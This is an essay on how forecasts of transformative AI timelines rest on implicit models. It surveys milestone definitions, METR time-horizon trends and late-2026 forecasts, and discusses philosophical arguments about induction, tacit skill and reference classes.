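# Implicit models behind forecasts of transformative AI timelines

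## What a timeline forecast says and how forecasts are made

A timeline forecast is a statement of how likely an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone is to arrive by given dates. The milestone that attracts most of the public interest is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters use an explicit model, which is a set of assumptions written down precisely enough that someone else can derive the forecast from them. Others make judgemental forecasts by weighing the evidence in their heads and choosing a number. Any unstated assumptions that lead them from the evidence to the number make up an implicit model.

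Suppose an engineer and a professor both give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The engineer calculated the date in a spreadsheet, using estimates of computing power, improvements in algorithms, and a threshold. Anyone who doubts the date can change an estimate and see how the date changes. The professor has followed the field for twenty years, and 2035 feels about right to her. She may be relying on a trend she has never plotted, the dates her colleagues give, or a picture of one last obstacle and how long such obstacles usually take to overcome. It is hard to find out which, partly because "50% by 2035" leaves much unspecified, including what exactly is supposed to happen by then.

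### The milestones

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its consequences in 2016, and later modellers often translated his definition into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Most of the milestones that people forecast are instead defined by what AI systems can do.

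Two definitions come from surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In October 2023, respondents put the two dates 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close because occupations consist of tasks. The wording of the questions may partly explain the gap. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the label HLMI differently, for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

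The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An SAR is roughly an AI that, working alone, a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives separate dates for SAR and for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Forecasters disagree about how far apart the two milestones are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects an SAR to build its own successors, so that TED-AI follows quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually reject that step because they think progress outside AI research will be held up by the need for things like data from other fields, which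 even a brilliant AI researcher cannot produce by thought alone. A forecaster therefore has to take a side in this dispute to derive a TED-AI date from an SAR date.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, instead requires a single unified system to pass a list of tests. In Manifold's copy of the question, one of these is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. A system could pass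 such tests and still be too expensive or unreliable to replace professionals such as accountants.

### Capability, deployment and effects

Some of the confusion about timelines comes from mixing up three dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

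The survey milestones are defined by capability. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is somewhat closer to deployment because it requires the system to be on sale, while transformative AI arrives only when the effects do. Getting from a capability forecast to a forecast of transformative AI therefore requires a large assumption about the lag between them, which could be anywhere from almost nothing to forty years. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch), and Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

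### A forecast is a curve

A full forecast gives, for every date, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. This probability rises over time from near zero towards a ceiling, which may be below 100%. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%. The forecaster would find arrival as early as the 10% date or as late as the 90% date surprising but not absurd. The same forecast can be expressed as a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived yet.

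If the engineer's spreadsheet implies a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Counting from the start of 2027, nine years remain until the end of 2035, so a 50% chance of arrival by then implies an *h* of about 7.4%. The engineer's curve passes 10% during 2028 and does not reach 90% until late 2056. The professor says that one hard problem remains and is unlikely to be solved before 2032, so she puts the hazard rate at 2% a year through 2031 and 14% a year after that. Her median is also 2035, but her 10% point falls at the start of 2032 and her 90% point in 2046.

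| | Chance by end of 2030 | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 27% | 2028 | 2035 | 2056 |
| Professor | 8% | 2032 | 2035 | 2046 |

These forecasts share a headline but are very different for someone deciding what to do in the next four years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the engineer's median moves out to 2039 because the engineer assumes a constant hazard rate, while the professor, who didn't expect it by then, has little to revise.

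Published forecasts often give only one point on a probability distribution, and readers fill in the rest. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, which it says "maybe" meant a median of about 2070. Converting one figure to the other requires guessing the shape of the distribution. Metaculus avoids this problem by having users enter whole distributions. At one earlier point, with 1,499 forecasters, its combined distribution had a median of April 2030, with the middle half running from October 2026 to April 2038 and 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199.

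### Where the numbers come from

Expert surveys ask many researchers the same questions once. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a probability and a year from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. Respondents' answers don't show how they arrived at their numbers. Because a gamma curve always rises toward 100%, the fitting also assumes that the event will eventually happen, even if a respondent thinks it may never happen.

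Standing panels survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions every month to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people who scored high on accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Panel members also write rationales for their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these rationales. It also finds that only about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The rationales are much less explicit than a model, because a reader can seldom recompute a forecast from its rationale.

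Anyone can enter a forecast on a prediction platform, which then combines the entries. Metaculus users attach "key factors" to the AGI question, such as strict regulation or a collapse in funding, and label whether each would hasten or delay the date. They don't weight these factors, so the combined date comes with a lot of commentary but no single argument for it.

Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend into the future. Many recent forecasts extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how it measures this horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, mostly of software work. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped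 curve to the agent's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of forty hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person forty hours. The system may need far less time than that, and it may be unable to do a person's job for a week.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours.

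METR's newest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from 20 November. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The measurements for long tasks are rough. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). One correction for such noise would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). But if the error stays constant, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30% error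 shifts a forecast date by less than two months and a 60% error by less than five.

A bigger difficulty is that a rising horizon yields a date for AGI only once someone has decided how long a horizon is enough and whether tidy software tasks represent work in general. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, uses the steeper trend to reach a median forecast of three years to AGI, even though its author expects the growth to slow.

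Forecasters who extrapolate say which trend they are extending, but often say much less about why it should continue. Cotra's January forecast is unusually open about this. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019, which anyone can check, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that the recent pace was faster and used her judgement to raise her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

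Explicit models leave the fewest assumptions unstated. The AI Futures Model, for example, simulates how AI speeds up its own development by helping with AI research. But even its final "all-things-considered" forecast is the model's output adjusted by judgement, so the number that newspapers quote may not be derivable from the equations.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In early November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that simply extending this acceleration gives superintelligence within a year if it compounds. Several forecasters revised their dates within days. The table has the newest figure from each source.

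| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | First general AI system publicly announced | 15 April 2030 |
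| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the column differ partly because the forecasts were made at different times. The LEAP panellists answered half a year before METR's investigation, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest reason for their own revision. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of that group, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The Metaculus estimate for the question Barnett opened there in 2020 has also moved, and in October 2025 it was October 2033.

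The LEAP medians are also conditional. The median year of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone with exactly those views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance would not reach 50% until the later 2050s.

Some of the disagreement is real. Mowshowitz and Tadepalli had read the same METR report as Lifland and colleagues, and Tadepalli still thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely. None of the rows in the table is a forecast of transformative AI. To derive one from TED-AI in 2027 or a Metaculus date in 2030, a reader must also estimate how quickly firms and governments would put such systems to use, which the table does not include.

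## Whether every forecast relies on a model

The professor who at first said only that 2035 felt about right would probably have denied having a model. Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that people like her have one anyway. He builds computer simulations of epidemics and societies, and the paper began as a keynote address to others who do the same. When sceptics ask him why anyone should model, his favourite answer is "You are a modeler", and when they ask if he can validate his model, he asks if they can validate theirs. He argues that anyone who ventures a projection, or imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold, is running some model. Usually the model is implicit, meaning that the person has not written down the assumptions, checked them for consistency, worked out what follows from them or compared them with data. On this view, people can choose only whether to write their models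 down.

Epstein's retort is a good one, but he doesn't argue for his claim that every forecaster is running a model, and his examples make it look easier to defend than it is. Someone who imagines an epidemic has to imagine people infecting one another, so she is fairly obviously running a model. But someone who predicts transformative AI in 2035 may have picked the year without imagining how it would come about.

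### Three meanings of "implicit model"

An implicit model is supposed to lead a forecaster from the evidence to a number, and the word "lead" can mean several things here.

The claim that every forecast relies on a model may be about what goes on in the forecaster's head. If the professor pictures one last obstacle, remembers how long earlier obstacles took and counts forward from today, that picture is her *working model*. Whether she has one is a question about her psychology and is hard to settle, partly because psychologists have used the idea of a mental model so loosely. *Mental Models Concepts* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) quotes a complaint from the 1980s that the phrase "mental models" is used everywhere but hardly ever explicitly defined. The philosophers Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, offer a usable account, in which a person who reasons from a mental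 model draws on an implicit understanding of the real thing to do something like simulate its behaviour. A scale model of a bay is different, because the water in it moves the same way whatever the user believes. A mental model's predictions depend a good deal on the person using it, so two professors who both picture one last obstacle could get different dates.

A *fitted curve* is any function that reproduces the forecasts. Suppose the professor had never mentioned an obstacle and given only her 10%, 50% and 90% dates. An analyst could still find that a hazard rate jumping from 2% to 14% a year in 2032 reproduces all three. Countless other functions would too, and the professor may never have thought of any of them.

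The *supporting assumptions* are the claims that would have to be true for the forecast to be reasonable, given the forecaster's evidence. The professor's evidence is what she has seen of the field in twenty years. If that evidence makes 50% by 2035 reasonable, something about those twenty years must be a guide to the next nine. She may never have asked herself what it is, or she may have asked and got it wrong, as when a doctor prescribes the right drug on a mistaken theory of how it works.

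### The argument in steps

Epstein's claim becomes easier to test when someone spells out the reasoning that could support it:

1. A timeline forecast assigns probabilities to dates.
2. The forecaster arrives at these probabilities by responding to evidence.
3. The same evidence fits many possible futures, in which the milestone arrives at different times or never.
4. To favour some of these futures over others, the forecaster needs assumptions about what will carry over from the past.
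5. Such assumptions amount to a model.

If all five statements are true, every timeline forecast relies on a model. Most of them face a serious objection.

### People who give no number

A historian who answers "I have no idea" when asked about transformative AI has assigned no probabilities. She has also made no projection, so Epstein's claim does not apply to her.

It can be hard to infer a probability from the actions of someone who declines to give one. For instance, paying into a pension that she cannot touch until 2055 may make sense whether the chance of transformative AI by then is 10% or 60%. Whether she ought to give a number is a separate question. But few people suspend judgement completely. Someone might say that nobody can predict artificial general intelligence and then add that it certainly won't come this decade. The second claim is a forecast and needs support like any other.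 A range is a forecast too. Someone who puts the chance by 2035 "somewhere between 10% and 60%" has ruled out 5%, and must have some reason for doing so.

Modellers can also admit ignorance. Epstein thinks the best thing about modelling is that it teaches an "iron commitment" to the words "I don't know", by which he means keeping every belief open to revision by evidence. The argument would apply to the historian if she made a forecast, but she has made none.

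### People who borrow a number

A student who knows nothing about AI hears a professor give 2035 as the date for transformative AI, and repeats it. He has looked at no evidence about AI, so his forecast seems to be a counterexample to the idea that forecasts respond to evidence.

However, the student has responded to evidence about the professor. He knows that she has worked in the field for twenty years, and he has some idea of what such people tend to know. His forecast is reasonable only if her judgement on this subject is better than a guess and she means roughly what he does by "transformative AI". These are assumptions about how a number came about, and they include no theory of how AI will develop. Because the student has a timeline without such a theory, his deference refutes one ambitious reading of Epstein, that everyone with a timeline has a theory of AI progress, at least implicitly.

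Many people defer only in part. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that their stated probabilities may differ a little from their full view, which includes deferring to others. Suppose a forecaster's own reading of the evidence leads her to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030, while people she respects say 50%. Weighting the two equally gives 35%, while giving her own estimate four-fifths of the weight gives 26%. The evidence about AI doesn't determine the weight, so she has to judge how much the others know that she doesn't, and whether they reached 50% independently.

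If the professor takes her date from her colleagues and they take theirs from her, they will all agree without having learned anything about AI. The student's forecast of 2035 is informative about AI only if someone in the chain of deference drew a conclusion from evidence about AI. The student then relies on that person's assumptions without knowing what they were.

### Why the evidence does not supply a date

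The claim that predictions need assumptions as well as evidence is old. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Hume asked why anyone expects bread to be nourishing. Even if yesterday's bread was nourishing, it does not follow that a similar-looking loaf will be nourishing tomorrow, unless we assume that the future will resemble the past. Experience cannot prove this assumption without circularity, because every argument from experience relies on it.

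Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, thought that Hume had left out the hardest part, which is saying *how* the future will resemble the past. "Regularities are where you find them," he wrote, "and you can find them anywhere." In one of the lectures that became the book, he pointed out that every word his audience had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, and he hoped nobody would conclude that all the words still to come would also precede it. His famous example uses an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue.

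AI forecasting has a case similar to the lecture example. Every year so far has ended without transformative AI, and a person who projects that pattern will expect the same of the following years. But machines have also kept doing things that experts had called decades away, and projecting that pattern leads a person to expect transformative AI sooner than the experts do. Both patterns are real, so a forecaster can't choose between them just by noticing that they are patterns.

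Goodman claimed that if nothing limits which generalisations the evidence may support, any data will "confirm" any prediction. He illustrated the claim but didn't prove it, and Becker (1977) supplied the missing argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*. A forecaster who says she is "just following the data" has therefore already decided which patterns in the data to take seriously.

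The mathematics of probability leads to the same place. Take the time horizon, which stood at about a working week in November 2026. One hypothesis is that it will go on doubling every 3.6 months, which would bring it to a working year of 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028. A rival hypothesis is that it will double at that pace until the end of June 2027 and then stop for good at about 160 hours. The two agree about every measurement that anyone has made so far. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can be written as

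odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if the second is true).

Here the ratio in brackets is 1, so the data don't change the odds. A forecaster may well think continued doubling is a thousand times more likely than a dead stop on a particular day in June, since she knows of nothing that would cause one. But that judgment comes from her knowledge of chips, money and research, not from the horizon measurements. The measurements up to November 2026 also can't distinguish continued doubling from a gradual slowdown that starts in mid-2027, which is far more plausible than a dead stop.

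Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general rule of reasoning, such as "extend the simplest pattern", works everywhere. If he is right, a forecaster can't rely on such a rule to avoid making assumptions about AI in particular. When some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, chemists readily infer that all of them do, but when some samples of wax melt at 91°C, it would be rash to infer that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is good because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. On Norton's view, every inference from experience is justified by facts like these, each of which holds only within its own domain. Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.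 Much of the argument over time horizons is about whether tasks that take a person a week are alike enough, as samples of bismuth are, to support inferences from some of them to the rest.

Richard Dawid disputes Norton's rule that inferences from experience need factual support. He adapts a thought experiment of Norton's own, in which a ball rests on top of a dome shaped so that Newton's laws allow it to start sliding at any moment but assign no probability to any of them. Dawid thinks some inferences about the adapted case are reasonable even though no local fact supports them. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, defends Norton. If Dawid is right, the rule has exceptions, but AI forecasts are not among them, because AI forecasters have plenty of local facts to go on, such as budgets and chip supplies, and would change their dates if those facts changed.

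### Skill without theory

The objection that best suits the professor comes from Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*. People know how to do many things without being able to explain how. A cyclist who starts to tip over stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off. Medical students need weeks of practice to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and no teacher can put into words what they learn.

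Prediction can work in the same way. Polanyi describes a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked, they could not identify the syllables. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result for years and then confirmed it. The participants were making correct forecasts from evidence without any assumptions they could have written down, and the professor's feeling about 2035 might be of the same kind. Polanyi also argues that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. If so, even the engineer's spreadsheet depends on an unwritten sense of which estimates are sensible.

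All this weakens the claim that every forecaster has a working model made of assumptions she could state if she tried. Hume would have agreed, since he thought it absurd to suppose that a child who has burned a finger on a candle uses reasoning to conclude that it should avoid the next one.

But these skills still depend on supporting assumptions. The cyclist stays up because the relation between speed, lean and radius holds, whether or not she has heard of it. The people in the experiment were right about the shocks because Lazarus and McCleary kept pairing them with the same syllables. If the experimenters had switched the syllables, the same skill would have produced wrong answers. Norton says more generally that the facts that license an inference do so even if the person drawing it is unaware of them, just as people can reason validly from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" without knowing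 the term "disjunctive syllogism".

Forecasters who reason by analogy also rely on an assumption. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes theories that relate to reality through rules from theories that do so through cases. Someone who says that AI today feels like the internet in 1995 is reasoning from a case. She needs no law about how technologies spread, but the two have to be alike in the respects that affect timing. A general resemblance is not enough, just as, in Hume's example, nobody expects all eggs to taste the same because they look alike.

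Unlike a cyclist, the professor has had no direct feedback on the kind of judgment she is making. A beginner on a bicycle finds out within seconds whether a correction was right, and the people in the experiment either got a shock or did not. Nobody has yet been able to check a hunch about transformative AI against its arrival. The professor has had feedback on smaller matters, like how long it took researchers to solve a benchmark or ship a product, and she has to assume that her feel for those carries over to something much bigger, which it may. Analysing the concept of a model will not show how well expert intuition does against formulas, which has to be tested by experiment.

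### Whether the conclusion is trivial

A critic can accept everything so far and still find it trivial to say that everybody has a model. Any set of answers fits some function. If having a model requires only that such a function exists, then even a person who reads answers off a page of random digits has one.

The critic is right about fitted curves. According to Winsberg and Harvard, a model represents something only because a user takes it to stand for that thing in a way that helps her reason about it. The solar system, for example, was not a model of the atom until Niels Bohr used it as one. Similarly, the function that an analyst fits to the professor's dates may become the analyst's model without becoming the professor's.

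The supporting assumptions have more content, because they affect how the professor should respond to news. Suppose that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, but somebody announces a convincing solution to what she thinks is the last hard problem. Under her original hazard rates, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 would be 49%. If her dates depended on that problem, she should move to the higher rate of 14% a year immediately, which raises the chance to 65%. If they depended on what her colleagues were saying, she has no reason to change her rates until she hears from them. The same curve fits her original dates in both cases, so she needs the assumptions to work out which response is right. The assumptions can also be false or conflict with her other beliefs.

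Several sets of assumptions would make 50% by 2035 a reasonable forecast. She could assume, for example, that one obstacle remains and will take about nine years to overcome, that her colleagues are well informed, or that the chance is a steady 7.4% a year. The argument establishes that she needs some such set, but not which one, and she may never have settled on one.

Another objection is that these assumptions are not a model. By Winsberg and Harvard's standard, claims that nobody has ever used to reason about AI are no more a model than the unused solar system was. That seems fair, and anyone who objects to the word can speak of assumptions instead. The argument still shows that every forecast that responds to evidence depends on claims about what the evidence is a guide to, and that these claims can be true or false whether or not the forecaster has noticed them. Epstein made the stronger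 claim that everyone who ventures a projection is *running* a model. This is probably true of the many forecasters who think a process through, but not of the student or the people who learned to expect a shock.

### Hard cases

**Copying a platform.** Someone looks up the Metaculus question on the first general AI system, finds a median of April 2030, and gives that as her own date. Like the student, she defers, but to a formula that combines many people's entries, so her assumptions are about crowds and that formula. If she has been copying the site since October 2025, her date has moved by three and a half years without her learning anything about AI. If she gives April 2030 as her date for *transformative* AI, she has also assumed, perhaps unknowingly, that there will be almost no lag between capability and effects.

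Suppose a man writes the years from 2027 to 2126 on slips of paper, draws 2041 at random and announces it as his median. He has assigned a probability to a date without responding to any evidence, so the argument does not apply to him. Some claims would make 2041 a sensible median, but he does not rely on them, because he would have announced 2087 just as confidently if he had drawn it. Epstein's "anyone" therefore has to exclude him, but this exception does little to weaken Epstein's claim.

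If the man described the hat instead of the slip, he would be making a real forecast, with a 1% chance for each year and a median at the end of 2076. It would be an odd forecast, because he would have to believe that transformative AI is exactly as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2100, and certain to arrive by 2126. "Ignorance priors" like this one, which spread the probability evenly, still make assumptions.

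**Adjusting by feel.** A professional forecaster starts with a base rate of 2% a year for technologies of this size, which gives a 17% chance over the nine years to the end of 2035. AI progress looks unusually fast to him, so he doubles the rate to 4% and gets 31%. The base-rate calculation is a very small explicit model. His beliefs about AI in particular enter only through the doubling, and he cannot say why he doubled the rate instead of tripling it.

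A forecaster who doubles a rate by feel may still be relying on a model. Pesonen argues that people who work with computer models internalise parts of them, which changes their implicit understanding of the subject. A forecaster who spent years with growth models might double the rate because of a result he once worked out and has since forgotten.

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay on what forecasters leave out, describes a 2022 case in which Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked some of them about the risk from AI. The questions came from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks the risk into six parts. The essay reports that none of the superforecasters appeared to appeal to a model of any kind in their answers, though they may have used models that they did not mention. They also accepted Carlsmith's way of dividing up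 the problem, at least while answering, because the questions were drawn from his model.

The essay says this habit is why forecasters persuade one another so little. In a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptical superforecasters spent 80 hours on the subject with people who disagreed with them, and moved their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 0.12%. The essay says the two sides would probably have converged more if they had worked from models with numbers that each side could change. That is plausible, but nobody ran the exercise both with and without such models, and people can also disagree at length about a model's numbers.

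If someone asks a language model for the chance of transformative AI by 2035 and it outputs 40%, the forecast does not fit the usual contrast between written and unwritten models. A language model is a mathematical function whose numbers are all stored in a file, and anyone with the file and the same settings could recompute the 40%. But the file does not contain assumptions in a form that a person could read and dispute, so it is not an explicit model of AI progress, even though the calculation is completely written down.

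The output doesn't show whether the system has anything like a working model. It may have produced 40% because numbers of that size were common in its training text, which would make it similar to the student who repeats what he has heard. Or training may have produced some internal representation of how computing power and research lead to new capabilities. One test is to change the facts in the question, for instance by supposing that chip production halves, and see whether the probability changes in a sensible way. If it changes just as much when someone rewords the question, there may be no stable forecast to explain.

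In either case, the person who acts on the 40% has to assume that the training text was a good guide to the subject and that nothing important has happened since it ended. Text from before November 2026, for example, would not include METR's investigation of Anthropic. On Winsberg and Harvard's account, she also makes the system a model of AI progress by using it as one, much as Bohr made the solar system a model of the atom.

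### What does not follow

The fact that everyone has a model doesn't show that the written ones are better, though people who build models may be especially tempted to think so. Epstein makes the more limited case that other people can replicate an explicit model's results, test it against past cases, and vary its assumptions to find out which ones matter most. He doesn't see how anyone could do the last of these with a model in the head. None of this makes the model's predictions accurate. He lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build models, and points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes very well but can't be used to predict when or where the next one will strike. A theory of AI progress could similarly explain why capabilities grow without providing a useful date.

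Writing an assumption down does not improve it. According to Winsberg and Harvard, how far to trust a mathematical model depends on where its parts came from. When climate modellers calculate how much heat the Earth radiates, they use a law that physicists derive from quantum mechanics. When they calculate how clouds form, they have to use rougher formulas pieced together from experiments, field observations and, more recently, machine learning. A part that comes only from someone's sense of what is plausible is only as reliable as that sense. If the engineer's threshold for transformative AI is a guess, it remains a guess when he enters it in a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet with a bad guess in it can easily do worse than the professor's hunch, and whether written models do better on average has to be judged from their track record.

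Although everyone assumes something, some assumptions are better than others. Epstein's question to the sceptic, "Can you validate yours?", can obscure this if people use it to end a conversation. It shows that the sceptic also has assumptions to defend, but it doesn't defend the modeller's. The inferences about bismuth and wax both need an assumption, but the assumption about wax is false. Hidden assumptions differ in the same way, and sometimes one can find out which are better. Norton recommends learning more of the facts that an inference depends on. While the man with the hat has nothing to look up, the professor could look up how long earlier "last obstacles" in AI took to overcome, and whether they turned out to be the last.

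## Base rates, ignorance priors and trend lines as models

If the professor looked up how long researchers took to overcome earlier obstacles in AI, and used the average for the one she thinks remains, she would be forecasting from a base rate. She could instead extend a trend line, or start from ignorance and lower the odds with each year that passes without transformative AI. All three methods need assumptions about AI, though many people regard them as ways to forecast without a theory. The arithmetic is short, so anyone can change one assumption at a time and see how far the forecast moves.

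### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is the frequency of some outcome in a set of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called forecasting from base rates the "outside view" and forecasting from the details of the case the "inside view". *Inside Outside View*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who can do 20% of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. But she finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, and this one is due in thirty days, so the outside view suggests thirty.

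The outside view is convincing here because the past cases are so similar, with the same person doing the same sort of work. Nobody has built AGI before, so a forecaster has to choose among many looser classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, which have different death rates. The only class that matches him in every respect has one member. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who don't define probabilities as frequencies. On his account, the chance of dying given that a man smokes and the chance given that he runs marathons are both valid probabilities, but that doesn't settle which one should guide a decision about this man.

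Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how the probability a forecaster gives AGI depends on the choice of reference class. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. In an example with made-up figures, researchers solve a quarter of hard problems in computer science within twenty years. A forecaster who counts AGI as such a problem would give it a chance of about 1 in 60 of being developed in the first year of research. Technologies that automate as much work as AGI would automate appear less than once a century, which suggests an annual chance below 1 in 100. Comparing AGI with the ambitious goals of whole scientific fields suggests only that the chance should be above 1 in 1,000. AGI fits all three descriptions. Davidson imagines someone who gives little weight to the class of hard problems because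 AGI seems more like a large collection of them, which is already an opinion about what AGI consists of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has long objected to the outside view because choosing the reference class already builds a view of AI into the forecast. Someone who groups AI with electricity and the computer will expect decades of gradual adoption, while someone who groups it with the emergence of humans will expect a much bigger break with the past. Yudkowsky also complains that people often use the term "reference class forecasting" for mere analogy, which relies on fewer cases and looser similarities.

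In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo recommends giving up the term "outside view" and naming the method actually used. He had noticed people using the term for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He lists things people call the outside view and things they call the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, yet the other uses benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. His advice seems right for AI timelines, where "on the outside view, AGI is far off" may summarise a dataset or a gut feeling.

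Kokotajlo still likes reference classes, with good reason. The person with the five-day plan can see every step and no reason for delay, but the same was presumably true of her earlier projects. A detailed story about how AI will develop can mislead in the same way, and a forecaster who starts from a base rate has to explain why this case should be different. Base rates also make it possible to check forecasts for consistency. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that a prior drawn from Davidson's classes should also work for other technologies in them, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. A forecaster who gives AGI a much higher chance than mind reading is relying on some further belief about AI, which others can ask the forecaster to state.

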